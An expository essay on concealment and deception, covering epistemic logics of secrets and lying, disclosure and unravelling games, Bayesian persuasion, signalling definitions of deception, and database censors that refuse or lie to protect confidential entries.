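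Even a keeper who would be content with ignorance may choose a plan that can't work without a false belief. Athanasius wanted only to escape, but he needed his persecutors to believe that he was still ahead of them, so the false belief was his means, as it was for Clapper on Fallis's reading. The merchant who confines his crew can charge the same high price whether or not a buyer has a false belief about the ships, so her mistake is a side effect, even if he foresees it. Similarly, in Cohen's example, Paul sets out to make Mary like him, and she forms some false beliefs that he did not intend and may not have foreseen.

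Someone who hides information intends a false belief when creating that belief is his goal or his means to another goal. Definitions of deception that require intention can cover both cases, but they exclude false beliefs that are only a side effect of hiding the information, even if he could predict them.

Whether someone who hides information is relying on a false belief can depend on the target. The owner who throws away the puppy's training pads may not care what an incurious visitor believes, as long as she takes the puppy home. But if the next visitor would certainly ask about housebreaking unless she already thought she knew the answer, the same act works only if the clean floor misleads her. Her false belief is then his means of getting her to take the puppy.

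They can also change over time. Suppose the merchant has kept his crew on board only to stop the news from spreading. A buyer remarks that obviously no more ships are coming, and he realises that she has stopped asking questions. If he now lets his sailors ashore because he expects that she won't bother to talk to them, he has begun to rely on her mistake.

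## Concealment and deception in the logic of knowledge and belief

A buyer who has a false belief about the ships doesn't know the truth about them, but she can also fail to know it without believing anything false. Logicians can prove both claims in a few lines using the logic of knowledge and belief, and they have used the same logic to define secrecy, lying and withholding more exactly than ordinary prose allows.

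### Worlds and arrows

Logicians usually represent knowledge and belief with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things might be. The grain buyer's case needs only two. In the ship world, which is the actual one, more grain ships are on their way to Rhodes, and in the no-ship world none are.

Arrows between worlds represent what she knows and believes. A knowledge arrow leads from one world to another if what she knows in the first does not rule out the second, and belief arrows work the same way for what she believes. Kp means that she knows the proposition *p*, and it is true in a world if *p* is true in every world her knowledge arrows lead to from there. Bp means that she believes *p*, and it is true in a world if *p* is true in every world her belief arrows lead to from there. The symbols ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then".

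Aldini, Fazio and colleagues (2024), in *The Logical Art of Keeping a True Secret*, include these three principles among their axioms:

- Kp → p. Whatever she knows is true, so a knowledge arrow leads from every world to itself.
- Kp → Bp. She believes whatever she knows, so every belief arrow runs alongside a knowledge arrow.
- Bp → ¬B¬p. Her beliefs are consistent, so at least one belief arrow leaves every world.

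Now let *p* be the proposition that more ships are coming, and suppose the buyer falsely believes that none are. Then:

1. B¬p → ¬Bp, because her beliefs are consistent.
2. ¬Bp → ¬Kp, because she would believe it if she knew it.

So *p* is true and she does not know it, which is factive ignorance. The converse fails, because an undecided buyer doesn't know about the ships either but has no false belief about them. The table shows where the buyer's arrows lead from the ship world in four situations.

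| The buyer | Knowledge arrows lead to | Belief arrows lead to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is undecided, and the merchant conceals the news | Both worlds | Both worlds | No knowledge and no belief either way |
| Believes the merchant's lie | Both worlds | The no-ship world | A false belief |
| Still believes the fisherman after the merchant has discredited him | Both worlds | The ship world | A true belief without knowledge |
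| Learns the truth | The ship world | The ship world | Knowledge |

Concealing the news from an undecided buyer leaves all her arrows in place. A lie that she believes changes only her belief arrows. Her knowledge arrow to the ship world has to stay, because that is the actual world and nobody can know something false.

A buyer who trusts the merchant will usually think she *knows* that no ships are coming. We can represent this by letting her knowledge arrow from the no-ship world lead only back to that world. In the ship world, she then believes that she knows something false. This is possible only if we reject a common axiom called negative introspection, which states that people who do not know something know that they do not know it. With that axiom, the buyer would know, and therefore believe, that she does not know that no ships are coming. Nobody with consistent beliefs could then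 mistake a false belief for knowledge. Aldini and colleagues leave out negative introspection, which makes their logic better suited to modelling deception.

### The formula for a true secret

With two people, each needs their own operators. Let the keeper be agent 1 and the target agent 2, so that K₁p means that the keeper knows *p*. Aldini and colleagues add an intention operator, where I₁p means that the keeper intends to bring about a state of affairs in which *p* is true. They then define keeping a true secret:

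S₁₂p := K₁p ∧ B₁¬K₂p ∧ I₁(p ∧ ¬K₂p)

In words, the keeper knows *p*, believes that the target does not know it, and intends that *p* be true without her knowing it. Only truths can be secrets in this sense, although Mahon also allows false secrets. The keeper only has to believe that the target doesn't know *p*, because he has no direct access to her mind. So the formula can be true of the man who keeps quiet about a divorce his friend has already heard about. Two merchants who both saw the ships could even keep them secret from each other, if each believed the other didn't know about them.

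The intention includes *p* itself to rule out some odd ways of keeping a secret. Aldini and colleagues imagine a machine that guards the private key of a Bitcoin wallet. If it destroyed the wallet, nobody could find out which key opens it, but there would no longer be a true statement to guard. The machine could also erase its only copy of the key. A further axiom excludes this, because it implies that anyone who intends *p* also intends to know *p*.

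This condition does not fit the merchant very well. He does not intend to bring more ships to Rhodes and might be delighted if they sank, so by the formula he is not keeping their approach secret. A better condition would require only that the keeper does not intend to make *p* false or to forget it.

One theorem of this logic is that nobody keeps a secret from herself. If someone did, she would know *p* and believe that she does not know it. But by one axiom, people who know something also know, and therefore believe, that they know it, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. The theorem depends on that axiom, which is not obviously true of real people. For example, a nervous student may know the answer to an exam question and think she is only guessing.

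Another theorem is that someone who keeps *p* secret also keeps it secret that he is doing so. Only truths can be secrets, so the buyer can't know that the merchant is keeping the approach of the ships secret unless she knows that they are approaching. Therefore, when the merchant believes and intends that she not know about the ships, he also believes and intends that she not know he is keeping the secret. The formula also requires him to know that he is keeping the secret and to intend to keep it. He knows it because in this logic people know their own beliefs and intentions. The proof that he intends it relies on the condition that he intends *p* to be true, so the theorem might not hold if that condition were weakened.

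The theorem does not imply that secret keepers always hide the fact that they have something to hide, although it may seem to. A thief knows that the owner of a bank card is keeping her PIN from him, but he does not know that she is keeping it secret that her PIN is 4071. Similarly, the buyer can know that the merchant is hiding either that ships are coming or that none are, without knowing which. The theorem therefore does not support Bacon's view that anyone who wants to keep a secret has to dissemble a little.

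The formula covers both hiding and deceiving, because all it requires about the target is that the keeper believes she does not know and intends that she not know. Setting aside the problem about intending *p*, it is true of the merchant whether he keeps quiet, confines his crew or lies. Fallis likewise counts deceiving as a way of keeping someone in the dark. Unlike his analysis, the formula also covers a merchant who wants only to take away the buyer's knowledge and does not mind if she keeps a true belief.

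The logic still distinguishes the liar's intention from that of someone who only hides the news. In this logic, anyone who intends something also intends whatever follows from it. By the two-line proof, if the buyer believes no ships are coming, it follows that she doesn't know they are. So a merchant who intends her to have the false belief also intends her not to know. But a false belief does not follow from ignorance, so a merchant who intends her not to know need not intend to deceive her. This is the right result for a merchant who foresees that some buyers will remain mistaken but does not rely on their mistake.

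The merchant can keep it secret that more ships are coming *and* that grain has become cheaper in Alexandria without keeping either fact secret on its own. He may believe that the buyer has not heard both pieces of news but have no idea which one she is missing, and he may not care which. A sailor can also keep it secret from the buyer that his captain is hiding the ships, without wanting to keep the ships secret from her.

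### Revealing and concealing as actions

The true-secret formula describes a single moment. *A Logic of Revelation and Concealment* (van der Hoek, Iliev and Wooldridge, 2012) models acts that change what people know. In this logic, facts are variables that can be true or false, and each person sees some of them. Two states of the world look the same to a person if every variable she sees has the same value in both. She knows whatever is true in all the states that look the same to her as the actual one. Revealing a variable to her adds it to the ones she sees, and concealing it from her removes it. Neither act changes the variable's value.

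They illustrate this with a committee of three, A, B and C, who are voting for one of themselves as chair. C is the current chair and stays on if nobody gets two votes. At first, the members see only their own votes. A votes for B, B votes for C, and C votes for B, so B wins. If someone reveals to C that A voted for B, C knows that B has won. C can also infer the value of a variable that is still hidden. C cannot see the separate variable for whether A voted for C, but knows that A did not, because C knows that each member votes for exactly one person.

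Van der Hoek and colleagues then describe a procedure in which someone reveals all the votes to the chair, the chair declares the winner, and the other members' votes are concealed from the chair again. They say that afterwards no member knows how another voted, but this seems to be wrong even in their own example. B voted for C, so anyone else needed both remaining votes to win. When B hears that B has won, B can work out that A and C both voted for B, provided that B knows the chair declares only real winners.

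In this logic, concealing something means making a person forget it unless she can infer it from what she still sees. This could be used in a login system that checks only a few characters of a user's password each time. The system should not retain those characters, or it would eventually hold the whole password.

The merchant's confinement of his crew is harder to represent. He is preventing the buyer from learning later whether ships are coming, but the buyer already cannot see this. In this logic, concealing a variable from someone who does not see it has no effect, so the confinement is equivalent to doing nothing.

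The logic has no belief operator, so concealing something can leave people ignorant but never mistaken. Who sees which variables is also public knowledge. If the merchant can see whether ships are coming, he could hide the answer from the buyer, but not the fact that he knows it.

### Lying as a change of arrows

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) treats a lie as an action that changes the hearer's beliefs. In the simplest version, an outside speaker announces something and everyone believes it. Each hearer then loses the belief arrows that lead to worlds where the announcement is false. An undecided buyer who hears that no ships are coming keeps only her arrows to the no-ship world. If she hears that ships are coming, she keeps only her arrows to the ship world. She treats both announcements the same way, and which one is a lie depends only on the actual world.

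Logicians can model a true announcement by deleting the worlds where it is false. This doesn't work for a lie, because it would delete the actual world. Instead, the model has to keep the ship world and remove only the buyer's arrows to it.

When one person in the model lies to another, the liar's own arrows must also stay as they were, or the merchant would end up believing his own lie. His statement now counts as a lie if he believes it is false, whether or not he is right. Van Ditmarsch defines "bluffing" as announcing something without having a belief about whether it is true. By this definition, Michael was bluffing when he assured Gertrude that the bridge was safe.

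The effect of a lie also depends on what the hearer already believes. Suppose the buyer trusts the fisherman, so that her belief arrows lead only to the ship world. If she accepts everything she hears, the merchant's lie removes all of them. She then believes every proposition, including both that ships are coming and that none are, because no arrow leads to a world where any proposition is false. The two-line proof no longer applies to her. Van Ditmarsch therefore also models hearers who reject whatever contradicts their beliefs and hearers who give up an old belief to accept a new one; real buyers do both, depending on whom they trust more.

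Speakers can also lie about what they know, and sometimes they learn something by doing so. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch discusses, Anne has the number 2 and Bill has the number 3. Each sees only their own number, but both know that the two are whole numbers from 0 upwards and differ by one.

Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number. Bill now knows that Anne does not have 0, since with 0 she would have known that he has 1. He then says, "I know your number." This is a lie, because he cannot tell whether she has 2 or 4. Anne reasons that he has either 1 or 3. With 3 he would not know her number, but with 1 he would know that she has 2. So if she believes him, she wrongly concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. If she had 4, she could not have reached a conclusion, because Bill would not have known her number with either 3 or 5. Her mistaken announcement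 therefore lets Bill work out that she has 2, which makes his earlier claim true.

### Withholding, half-truths and lies

Van Ditmarsch leaves out what speakers intend. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, include it in a logic with operators for belief, intention and communication. C₁₂p means that agent 1 communicates *p* to agent 2. They define lying and withholding information as follows:

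- Lying that *p*: C₁₂p ∧ B₁¬p ∧ I₁B₂p
- Withholding *p*: ¬C₁₂p ∧ B₁p ∧ I₁¬B₂p

A liar communicates something he believes to be false and intends the hearer to believe it. Someone who withholds information believes something to be true, does not communicate it, and intends the other person not to believe it. Withholding in this sense is always deliberate, so it amounts to concealing. It covers both the merchant who confines his crew and the one who stays quiet, since neither tells the buyer about the ships. It also covers the merchant who truthfully discredits the fisherman, if he wants the buyer to stop believing the report.

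Their definition of a half-truth involves two propositions. In their example, John wants to marry Mary and truthfully tells her that he has a permanent position at a company, but not that the company is almost bankrupt. He intends her to believe that he will have a stable income, which he believes to be false. He doesn't think she believes it yet, but he thinks she believes that a permanent position means a stable income.

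Sakama and colleagues prove that liars also withhold information. A merchant who tells the buyer that no ships are coming does not also communicate that some are, because in their logic no one can communicate a contradiction. He intends her to believe that none are coming, and so intends her not to believe that some are. He is therefore withholding the truth about the ships, just as John is withholding the fact that his income will not be stable.

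These definitions depend only on the speaker's behaviour, beliefs and intentions. Deception also depends on the hearer, so a lie or a half-truth deceives her only if it leaves her with a false belief. Withholding information can succeed without deceiving anyone, because the speaker intends only that she lack a belief. But Sakama and colleagues also define withholding something in order to make the hearer believe the opposite. A merchant does this if he keeps quiet about the ships because he thinks a buyer who hasn't heard about them will assume there are none. If she does, his plan has worked and she has a false belief.

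They nevertheless rank a half-truth as less dishonest than withholding, because the person telling it sincerely communicates something he believes. This ranking looks doubtful because John is trying to make Mary believe something false, while someone who merely withholds information may be content to leave her undecided.

Their formula for half-truths also conflicts with their claim that a half-truth may no longer lead the hearer to the false conclusion if the speaker adds another truth. The claim is correct, since Mary would probably not expect John to have a stable income if he also told her that the company was almost bankrupt. But the formula represents her inference as the belief that if John has a permanent position, he has a stable income. This implies that if he has a permanent position *and* the company is almost bankrupt, he has a stable income. So by the formula, John would still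 be telling a half-truth if he told her both facts and meant her to believe them. To avoid this, the logic would have to represent Mary giving up her assumption when she hears the bad news.

### What the logics leave out

None of the four logics has everything needed to describe the merchant and the buyer.

| Logic | Knowledge | Belief | Intention | Changes in knowledge or belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
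| Aldini and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Van der Hoek and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Van Ditmarsch | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sakama and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Combining the operators would solve only part of the problem. According to Aldini and colleagues, an earlier theory by Ismail and Shafie covers groups of keepers, the passage of time, and the conditions under which a secret is to be kept. But it uses belief instead of knowledge, so it can't express the difference between a true belief and knowledge.

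Arrows also represent what a person believes but not her reasons. If Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires, Ben's belief arrows lead to worlds with vampires whether Andrew used a drug or a book of false evidence. These logics therefore cannot express the condition that deception must work through evidence. They also cannot distinguish a true belief that fails to be knowledge because of a defeater from one that is true only by luck, like the tourist's belief about the barn.

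Nor do the buyer's arrows show whether the merchant said nothing or confined his crew, since they are the same in both cases.

These models also leave out deep ignorance, so a buyer who has never thought about other ships looks the same as one who has thought about them and is undecided. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that someone who cannot see whether *p* is true still knows, in their logic, that it is either true or false, while a person who is unaware of *p* does not know even that.

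The people in these logics also believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and where the logic includes knowledge, they know everything that follows from what they know. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge this as a basic difficulty with possible worlds. As a result, nobody can keep a logical truth secret, as Aldini and colleagues prove for their system. But a real person who has solved a difficult logic puzzle can hide the answer from a rival who has the same clues, although the answer follows from them. Real listeners also miss things, which is why a magician's misdirection works. Sakama and colleagues assume that hearers immediately take in whatever a speaker communicates, so in their logic a merchant who buries the news about the ships in an hour-long story has not withheld it.

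Finally, an arrow is either there or not, so these models cannot show how confident someone is. If a remark from the merchant lowers the buyer's credence that the ships are coming from 0.5 to 0.3 but she remains undecided, her arrows stay the same, even though she may now be willing to pay more for the grain.

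## What silence tells a reasoner who expects it

In the logics above, a merchant who says nothing leaves the buyer's arrows unchanged. But a shrewder buyer who knows that he is informed, and that he would speak up whenever the truth favoured him, can infer from his silence that it does not. Unlike an implicature, this inference doesn't require her to assume that he is being cooperative, only that he wants a good price.

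### Unravelling

Suppose grain comes in four grades, equally common and worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 drachmas a sack. Each seller has an inspector's seal that proves his grain's grade. He can show the seal or hide it, but he can't forge one. Buyers can't judge the grain themselves, so they pay what they think a sack is worth on average.

If no seller showed a seal, buyers would pay 2.5 drachmas. The grade 4 seller can get 4 by showing his, so he does. Once buyers realise this, they know that a sack without a visible seal is of grade 1, 2 or 3, and they pay 2 for it. The grade 3 seller now shows his seal too. That leaves grades 1 and 2, which fetch 1.5 on average, so the grade 2 seller follows. Buyers then know that a silent seller has grade 1, and they pay him 1 drachma. (The grade 3 seller would already have gained by showing his seal when the price was 2.5, but the order doesn't affect the result.)

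Economists call this process unravelling. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015), Jin, Luca and Martin trace the idea to several papers from around 1980, including one each by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Economists already knew that markets can work badly when sellers know more than buyers. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, the surprise was that the sellers' advantage need not cause difficulty if disclosure is free and the law against fraud keeps sellers truthful.

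The grade 1 seller can still withhold his seal, but the buyer knows his grade as surely as if she had seen the seal.

The merchant at Rhodes is in a better position. News that no other ships are coming would raise his price, but a merchant who met none on his voyage can't prove it. Buyers therefore can't distinguish his silence from that of a merchant who met ten. They may also doubt whether he knows anything about other ships.

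### When silence may be innocent

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers are reluctant to publish information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In his model, a manager may have no information to publish, so investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

The same change stops the grain market from unravelling completely. Suppose that the inspector reaches only half the sellers, whatever their grade, and that a seller can't prove that he has no seal. We can picture eight equally likely sacks, one of each grade with a seal and one of each grade without. The four sellers without seals have to stay silent. If the sealed sellers of grades 1 and 2 join them, the six silent sacks are together worth

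1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 13 drachmas,

or 13/6 each, about 2.17. This is more than 2, so the sealed grade 2 seller does better to stay silent, and the grade 1 seller does better still. It is less than 3, so the sealed sellers of grades 3 and 4 show their seals. No seller can gain by changing what he does, which makes this an *equilibrium*.

A buyer who reasons correctly pays 13/6 drachmas for a silent sack. A naive buyer doesn't ask why the seller is silent and pays 2.5, the average for all grain. She would pay 15 drachmas for the six silent sacks, although they are worth 13. Just by withholding their seals, the silent sellers have led her to believe falsely that their grain is as good as everyone else's. Her estimate was right for a sack chosen at random, but it became wrong when the sellers of good grain showed their seals and she did not lower it for the rest.

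### Right on average

The correct buyer doesn't know which of the six silent sacks she is looking at. Two are grade 1, two are grade 2, and one each is grade 3 and grade 4, so her credences in the four grades are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If she buys many silent sacks, a third of them will be grade 1, as she expects. She will overpay for some and underpay for others, and these errors will cancel out.

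The sealed sellers who hide their grades still profit when the buyer reasons correctly. They would receive 1 and 2 drachmas if they showed their seals, and they receive 7/6 and 1/6 more by staying silent, a total gain of 4/3. This money comes from the four sellers without seals, whose sacks each fetch 1/3 less than the 2.5 they would have fetched if everyone with a seal had shown it. When the buyer is naive, the four sellers lose nothing, and the hidden seals cost her 2 drachmas.

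In general, a correct reasoner's credence after receiving evidence must on average equal her credence before. If some results would make her more confident that a proposition is true, others must make her less confident. So nobody can expect to push her credences in one direction, whether by speaking or by staying silent. But she has to know how often sellers have seals and what they do with them, which is hard for a shopper to know.

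Being right on average doesn't protect her from bad decisions either. If she needs grain of grade 3 or better for a feast, she can have credences that are correct on average across many sacks and still not know whether to buy this one.

### The prosecutor's investigation

A keeper can exploit the decisions even of someone who reasons correctly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

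Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

Out of 100 defendants, the result then points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of these 60 are guilty. At a 50 per cent chance of guilt, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor wants. She therefore convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty.

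Her credences remain right on average. Her credence in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5 for 60 defendants and falls to 0 for the other 40, so the average is still 0.3. Only the rise changes her verdict, because she would have acquitted the other 40 anyway. The investigation doesn't help her, since she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100 and would have done the same by acquitting everyone.

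The size of the effect depends on her low standard of proof. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90 per cent likely, a similar investigation could make only about three innocent people look guilty, and she would convict about 33 defendants.

The prosecutor has to report whatever he finds, so he withholds nothing from the judge. He keeps her uninformed by not ordering the tests that would separate the innocent from the guilty, and neither of them ever gets that information. On Fallis's analysis, he may still be keeping her in the dark, because she is left undecided about an innocent defendant who looks guilty when a better investigation would have given her a true belief.

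### Whether people read silence correctly

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each round, a computer gave one participant, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing. A second participant, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Everyone knew that the five numbers were equally likely and that senders could not lie. In the main sessions, 324 people played 45 rounds each.

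If the game had unravelled completely, senders would have reported every number above 1, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever the sender was silent. Senders reported about 95 per cent of 4s and 5s but only 44.5 per cent of 2s, so the correct guess after silence was higher than 1. A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers.

| Version of the game | Average guess after silence | Average number hidden | 2s that senders reported | Participants' estimate of that share |
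|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 2.24 | 1.73 | 42% | 27% |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 2.28 | 1.80 | 43% | 28% |
| Changing roles, feedback each round | 1.90 | 1.68 | 50% | 32% |

Receivers treated silence as bad news, but they did not lower their guesses enough. Without feedback, their average guess moved about 60 per cent of the way from the naive guess of 3 to the correct one. Because receivers guessed well above 2, senders with a 2 earned more by hiding it.

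Some of the excess may be random error. No guess could be lower than 1, so mistakes about low numbers push the average up. Receivers guessed too high on average even when the sender had told them the number was 1. But the last column is evidence of a real misunderstanding. After the 45 rounds, participants who had been receivers estimated how often senders had reported each number. They knew that senders rarely reported a 1, but they underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3. They therefore believed that silence concealed higher numbers than it did. They weren't paid for accurate estimates, but their estimates closely matched their guesses in the game.

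Playing both roles did not help receivers much. Many people who shrewdly withheld low numbers as senders were too trusting as receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task may be harder because they must reason about what the sender would have done with other numbers. Raising payoffs tenfold did not significantly reduce receivers' losses either. In a version with ten possible secret numbers, receivers guessed 3.42 on average after silence, when the correct average was 2.62.

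Feedback after every round worked. Participants who learned the true number each time were guessing 1.50 in the last 15 rounds, close to the true average of 1.46. But a table of how often senders had reported each number, shown near the end of the session, made no significant difference. The published version of the study (2021) therefore concludes that many receivers are not sceptical enough about silence when they lack repeated feedback.

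Earlier experiments supported the theory more strongly. Jin and colleagues report that Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) found unravelling in an auction where sellers could disclose the quality of an asset, and that Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999) found it in another market experiment. Competition between bidders may correct pricing errors, a check that a lone guesser lacks, although Jin and colleagues think auctions also leave room for other biases.

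Evidence from real markets fits the newer experiment better. Most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to. Film studios tend to withhold their worse films from critics before release, and audiences don't fully account for this. However, companies can stay silent and customers can buy for other reasons, so this evidence can't isolate mistakes about silence as well as laboratory experiments can.

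### Skyrms's definition of deception

In his book *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms defines deception without mentioning beliefs or intentions, so that the definition also covers insects and bacteria. For Skyrms, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if senders send it systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense. He measures both by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth. Fallis and Lewis quote and criticise his account in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*.

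Ordinary concealment counts as deception under this definition. Suppose the sealed grade 1 seller keeps quiet and the buyer reasons correctly. His silence raises the probability of grade 1 from 1/4 to 1/3, but it raises the probability of grade 2, which is false, by the same amount. She overpays, giving him 13/6 drachmas instead of 1. By Skyrms's definition he has deceived her, although he only withheld a seal and she made no mistake.

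Fallis and Lewis object that such signals are not misleading. In their counterexample, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find it empty, so the probabilities change from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). The probability of the other empty cup has gone up, but you have learned something true and are closer to finding the ball. Skyrms's test can also count both a change in probabilities and its reverse as misleading. Suppose the ball is under the first cup and you start with equal probabilities. Evidence that raises the first two cups to 2/5 each and lowers the third to 1/5 counts as misleading, because it raises the probability of the second cup, which is empty. Evidence that then makes the three equal again also counts as misleading, because it raises the probability of the third cup, which is empty too.

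They propose instead that a signal misleads if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy, but one measure is the sum of squared differences, used earlier for the six prisoners. On that measure, the correct buyer's inaccuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.61 when the sealed grade 1 seller is silent, so he hasn't misled her, although he has kept her from learning more. The only silent sellers who mislead her are the two with unsealed grain of grades 3 and 4, who each raise her inaccuracy to 0.94. They aren't hiding anything, and they lose by staying silent, so they don't deceive her on either account.

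The corrected account still distinguishes concealing information from changing beliefs for the worse. This distinction undermines Skyrms's reply to Kant, who held that universal deception is impossible. Skyrms describes a game in which, he says, every signal is deceptive and yet no player has a reason to change strategy. Fallis (2015) replies in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* that these signals only leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been. They count as deception in Chisholm and Feehan's broad sense, which includes negative deception, but not in Kant's.

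The correction has the awkward consequence that a predatory firefly can imitate a mate's signal without deceiving the male it attracts. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. When this mimicry was new, the signal was misleading because it made a mate seem much more likely than a predator. But if males have since adapted to how often each kind of female sends the signal, it only rules out the possibility that no female is there, and raises the probabilities of mate and predator in the same proportion. Fallis and Lewis accepted this consequence but later changed their minds. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offer a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

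Their first answer seems right about the male's probabilities, but it surprisingly implies that a lie may not deceive. Suppose that half the merchants who reach Rhodes have met other ships, and that every merchant says he met none. A buyer who reasons correctly ignores what they say, and her credence that a given merchant met ships stays at 0.5. Each merchant who met ships has lied, but the lie only leaves her uninformed, as silence would have. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay, quotes an executive who asked whether a lie is really a lie if everyone knows about it. It is still a lie by Sorensen's definition, which requires only that the speaker assert what he does not believe.

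But a correct reasoner can still be deceived. Suppose only half the merchants who met ships deny it, and the rest admit it. Two thirds of all denials are then true, so a denial lowers the buyer's credence in the ships from 1/2 to 1/3. Her credences are right on average, but each merchant who lies moves her further from the truth.

Fallis and Lewis show that such signals can persist in equilibrium. In one of their games, an imaginary species has terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females in equal numbers. Terrestrial and amphibious females both do best if the male takes them to the beach. He would do slightly better to mate with terrestrial females on land and amphibious females in water, but he can't tell them apart by sight. If both types send the same signal, they only withhold their type, but his probabilities for terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic become (1/2, 1/2, 0) and he chooses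 the beach.

In another equilibrium there are two signals. Terrestrial females send the first 7 times out of 9, and amphibious females send the second 7 times out of 9. The beach is still the male's best choice after either signal. But when an amphibious female sends the first signal, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and his probability that she is terrestrial rises to 7/9. Fallis and Lewis call this deception because it misleads the male and is part of a strategy that gives her the best possible result.

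It is less clear that she benefits *from misleading him*, since she gets the same result when she withholds her type. Fallis and Lewis reply that the equilibrium explains why the signal persists, so it is not an accident. They criticise Skyrms on similar grounds. A misleading signal can benefit a sender more than revealing the truth but less than another signal she could send, so evolution may eliminate it. They also reject his condition that the receiver must lose out, because it excludes white lies for the hearer's good. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, adds that Skyrms's definition counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

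Neither definition identifies the naive grain buyer's mistake. Both use the probabilities that a signal supports, given how senders behave, rather than the credences a particular receiver ends up with, so they apply to her in the same way as to the buyer who reasons correctly. Looking only for a change in her credences would not help, because her mistake is that she leaves them unchanged, giving each grade a credence of 1/4 both before and after the seller's silence. If the seller keeps his seal hidden because he is counting on this mistake, he intends her to overestimate his grain and is trying to deceive her. A seller who hides his seal from a buyer who allows for his silence can hope only to leave her uncertain.

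## Agents that answer questions while protecting a secret

Keeping a secret is harder when answering a series of questions than when making a single decision, because answers that are harmless on their own can reveal the secret together. Studer and Werner (2014), in *Censors for Boolean Description Logic*, imagine six people who share two cars. A speed camera has photographed one of the cars, and the picture shows the driver's hair colour. A policeman phones the house, and a loyal gardener answers. Suppose the driver has red hair and Alice is the only redhead. The gardener won't say who was driving, but he may see no harm in describing the other five as blond or brunette. If he does, the policeman can work out that Alice was driving.

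Computer scientists study this problem in databases under the name *controlled query evaluation*. A program called a censor checks each answer before the user gets it. The censor keeps a log of the user's background knowledge and all earlier answers, and works out whether adding the true answer to the log would imply a secret. If it would, the censor either refuses to answer or lies, which here means only that it returns an answer that differs from what the database contains. Biskup and Weibert's *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation* traces the approach to two early proposals, one using refusal, by George Sicherman and two co-authors in 1983, and one using lies, by Piero Bonatti and two others in 1995. Joachim Biskup and Bonatti later compared the two methods and found that each had its own drawbacks.

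### When a refusal gives the secret away

In an example from Biskup and Weibert, a job applicant must be able to hide a terminal disease, but it is fine for an employer to learn that an applicant is healthy. If an agent refuses to answer when the record says that the applicant is ill and answers truthfully otherwise, an employer who knows this rule can infer the illness from the refusal.

Researchers in this field usually assume that the user knows the rule and the list of things that the censor protects. Their definition of confidentiality accounts for this by requiring that, for every database in which the secret is true, there is another in which it is not true and which gives the same answers to the same questions. The employer then can't tell which of the two she is querying.

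To meet this definition, the censor must sometimes refuse to answer even when the applicant is not ill. If every record lists the applicant as either "ill" or "healthy", the censor has to refuse every direct question about the disease. If some records have no entry for the disease, it can refuse for ill and healthy applicants, or for ill applicants and those with no entry. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) shows both options.

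To compare the options, suppose that 100 applicants have records, of which 5 have the entry "ill", 75 have the entry "healthy" and 20 have no entry. The last column gives the employer's credence that an applicant's entry is "ill" after she receives the answer that an "ill" entry produces. Her credence before she asks is 0.05.

| Rule | Record says "ill" | Record says "healthy" | No entry | Employer's credence |
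|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only for the ill | Refusal | "Healthy" | "No entry" | 1 |
| Refuse for the ill and the healthy | Refusal | Refusal | "No entry" | 0.06 |
| Refuse for the ill and those with no entry | Refusal | "Healthy" | Refusal | 0.2 |
| Lie for the ill | "No entry" | "Healthy" | "No entry" | 0.2 if she knows the rule, 0 if she trusts the answer |

Both of the wider refusal rules satisfy the definition of confidentiality, but one of them makes the employer four times as suspicious. If only one applicant had no entry, that rule would raise her credence to 5/6 and still satisfy the definition, because she would not be certain. *Belief Change Operations under Confidentiality Requirements in Multiagent Systems* (Tadros, 2013) notes that researchers call such definitions *possibilistic*. They concern what the user can rule out, while other definitions deal with probabilities.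 Probabilities likely matter more to a job applicant, since an employer can reject someone on a suspicion.

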